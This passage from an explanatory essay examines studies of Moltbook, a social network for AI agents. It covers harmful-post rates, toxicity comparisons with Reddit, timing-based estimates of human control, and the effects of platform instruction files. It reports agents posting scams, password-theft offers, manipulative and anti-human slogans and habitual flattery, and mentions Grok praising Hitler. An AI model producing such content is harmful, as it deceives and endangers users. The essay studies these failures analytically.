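| Malicious, such as scams or theft of passwords | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| All harmful | 18.3% | 27.6% |

Open hostility, the kind of text that Palmer and Schneier worry about, was a small part of both totals. Most of the rest was manipulation, the least reliable category. Experts who checked about 400 posts for 10a Labs disagreed with the software most often over this label, and the company warns that the software may apply it too broadly. The category includes flattery and anti-human rhetoric, so it could easily include posts by an agent playing a prophet.

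Spam inflated the total further. On January 31, two accounts that probably belonged to one operator published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in one minute. Thousands of them repeated a slogan that offered to trade votes and ended with "No more humans". If the software labeled all these posts harmful, they made up 17% of all harmful posts, and the harmful share would have been about 15.6% without them.

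Harmful items were also highly concentrated in the longer study, where ten of the 30,528 accounts wrote 20.5% of them. But these accounts posted so much in total that removing them would lower the harmful share only from 27.6% to about 25%, according to a calculation from the published figures for each account.

### Why another study found Moltbook polite

The figure of 18.28% seems to conflict with *AI-human hybrid conversations*, in which Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) found Moltbook much less toxic than Reddit. They scored 12,701 comments in 485 Moltbook threads with the classifier Detoxify. The average toxicity was 0.013, compared with 0.108 in 120 Reddit threads.

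Both results can be right because they measure different things. A message that offers free access to an AI model in order to steal the reader's password is malicious, but if it is polite, Detoxify would give it a low score. Chakraborty and colleagues also looked at comments in discussions of technology, games, relationships and entertainment, whereas the largest spam campaigns consisted of posts. The Moltbook threads didn't match the Reddit ones, so the agents may have had less to argue about.

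In a better-controlled comparison, the same researchers had a language model continue the 120 Reddit threads, sometimes as a generic participant and sometimes as a character based on the age, gender and writing style of real Reddit users. The generic comments had an average toxicity score of 0.028 and the in-character comments 0.035, both far below the 0.108 for people's comments. The in-character comments were similar to people's in length and in how often they used "I", but they were less rude.

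Giving the model more of the human discussion barely changed this. With 25 human comments in its context, the generic participant's toxicity was only 0.012 higher than with none. People in Cheng and colleagues' and Kim and colleagues' experiments reacted much more strongly to hostile comments. The two cases aren't fully comparable, since most of the comments given to the model were probably civil. But if the model had learned from online text to predict quarrels, they would likely have appeared in its threads.

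By contrast, some of Nudo and colleagues' digital twins were harsher than the people they imitated, but they were replying to posts about an election. Whether models exaggerated human hostility in these two studies depended on the subject and the prompt.

Moltbook's agents also rarely argued. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified comments and found that only 0.01% contradicted the post they answered. More than 90% of authors never returned to a thread they had started, so Moltbook had few of the repeat participants that a flame war requires.

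### People behind the agents

Even a reliable count of harmful posts on Moltbook wouldn't show what the models had learned from the internet, because people wrote or prompted an unknown share of the text. Security researchers found that roughly 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. An unsecured database also let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to distinguish agents acting alone from those directed by a person.

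The method relies on a schedule that wakes each agent at regular intervals to check the site. An agent left to itself should post at a fairly steady rhythm, while a person who steps in will disturb it. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation of 0 in the time between its posts. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of the six sensational stories that Li traced, such as the new religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

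A security breach allowed a partial check because Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. One would expect this if people were actively running those accounts.

But an agent can post at irregular times without human influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Moltbook changed the recommended schedule from every four hours to every 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of the two weeks that Li studied. An agent that followed both schedules would have had a mixture of long and short gaps, and could have looked human-influenced. Li also found no link between an agent's timing and whether its content suggested human direction, such as advertising. He thinks the two signs capture different kinds of influence, but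 one of them may instead be a poor measure. The number of autonomous agents is therefore uncertain, although the open database alone shows that readers couldn't assume an agent had written a given post.

Owners also influenced the agents that ran by themselves, by writing files that set out what the agents believed and how they spoke. An owner who asks for a menacing machine prophet will get menacing posts, even from a model with no such tendency of its own.

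### Instructions that changed behavior overnight

Moltbook itself gave every agent instruction files, which the agents repeatedly downloaded and followed. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old copies from the Internet Archive and compared activity before and after each change. New limits on what agents could do in their first 24 hours cut their average number of actions by 88%. A ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main forum reduced such posts there by 83%. After Moltbook added an instruction not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%.

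General advice had much less effect. One file had long encouraged agents to vote for good posts, but comments received more votes only after voting became an explicit step in the routine. Even then, the share of comments with any votes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Other habits, such as a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary, persisted through all the changes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the models.

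These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and other events sometimes happened at the same time. For example, the share of posts flagged as spam nearly doubled after Moltbook introduced puzzles meant to verify AI users, but the site had also relaxed its rules on following other accounts. Still, a sudden fall of 88% right after a limit took effect is hard to explain by anything other than the limit. The new rules didn't retrain the models, so the fall can't reflect a change in what they had learned.

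The habits that persisted are a better place to look for the influence of training. But flattery fits post-training that rewards agreeable answers better than it fits a corpus full of quarrels. To trace any habit to the corpus, researchers would at least need to know which model each agent used. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared about 74,000 posts and comments from Moltbook with 190,000 from matching communities on Reddit, but it had no information about the agents' models, their prompts or how independently they acted. A difference between the two sites could come from any of these.

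### What a case report can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. Tay showed that developers can't assume the public will treat a chatbot kindly. They also can't assume, after Grok, that post-trained behaviour will persist under every prompt. Kilcher's model showed that a model trained on a hateful forum can pass for one of its users.

Cases like these can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the conversations in which nothing went wrong. If a chatbot wrote a million public replies a day and one in 100,000 was vile, users would have ten vile replies a day to screenshot and share, while the other 999,990 would attract no attention. Companies could estimate the rate by having independent reviewers grade a random sample of replies, including those from ordinary days.

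Finding the cause requires changing one part of the system at a time. For Grok, xAI would have to run the same model on the same threads with and without the obsolete instructions. To measure the influence of the training text, it would have to repeat both runs with a second model trained on less extremist text. If the instructions produced praise of Hitler in both models, the training text would matter little. If they did so only in the original model, the failure would have required both the instructions and the training text. Outsiders can't run this test on commercial systems because they have neither the training text nor the means to train a second model.
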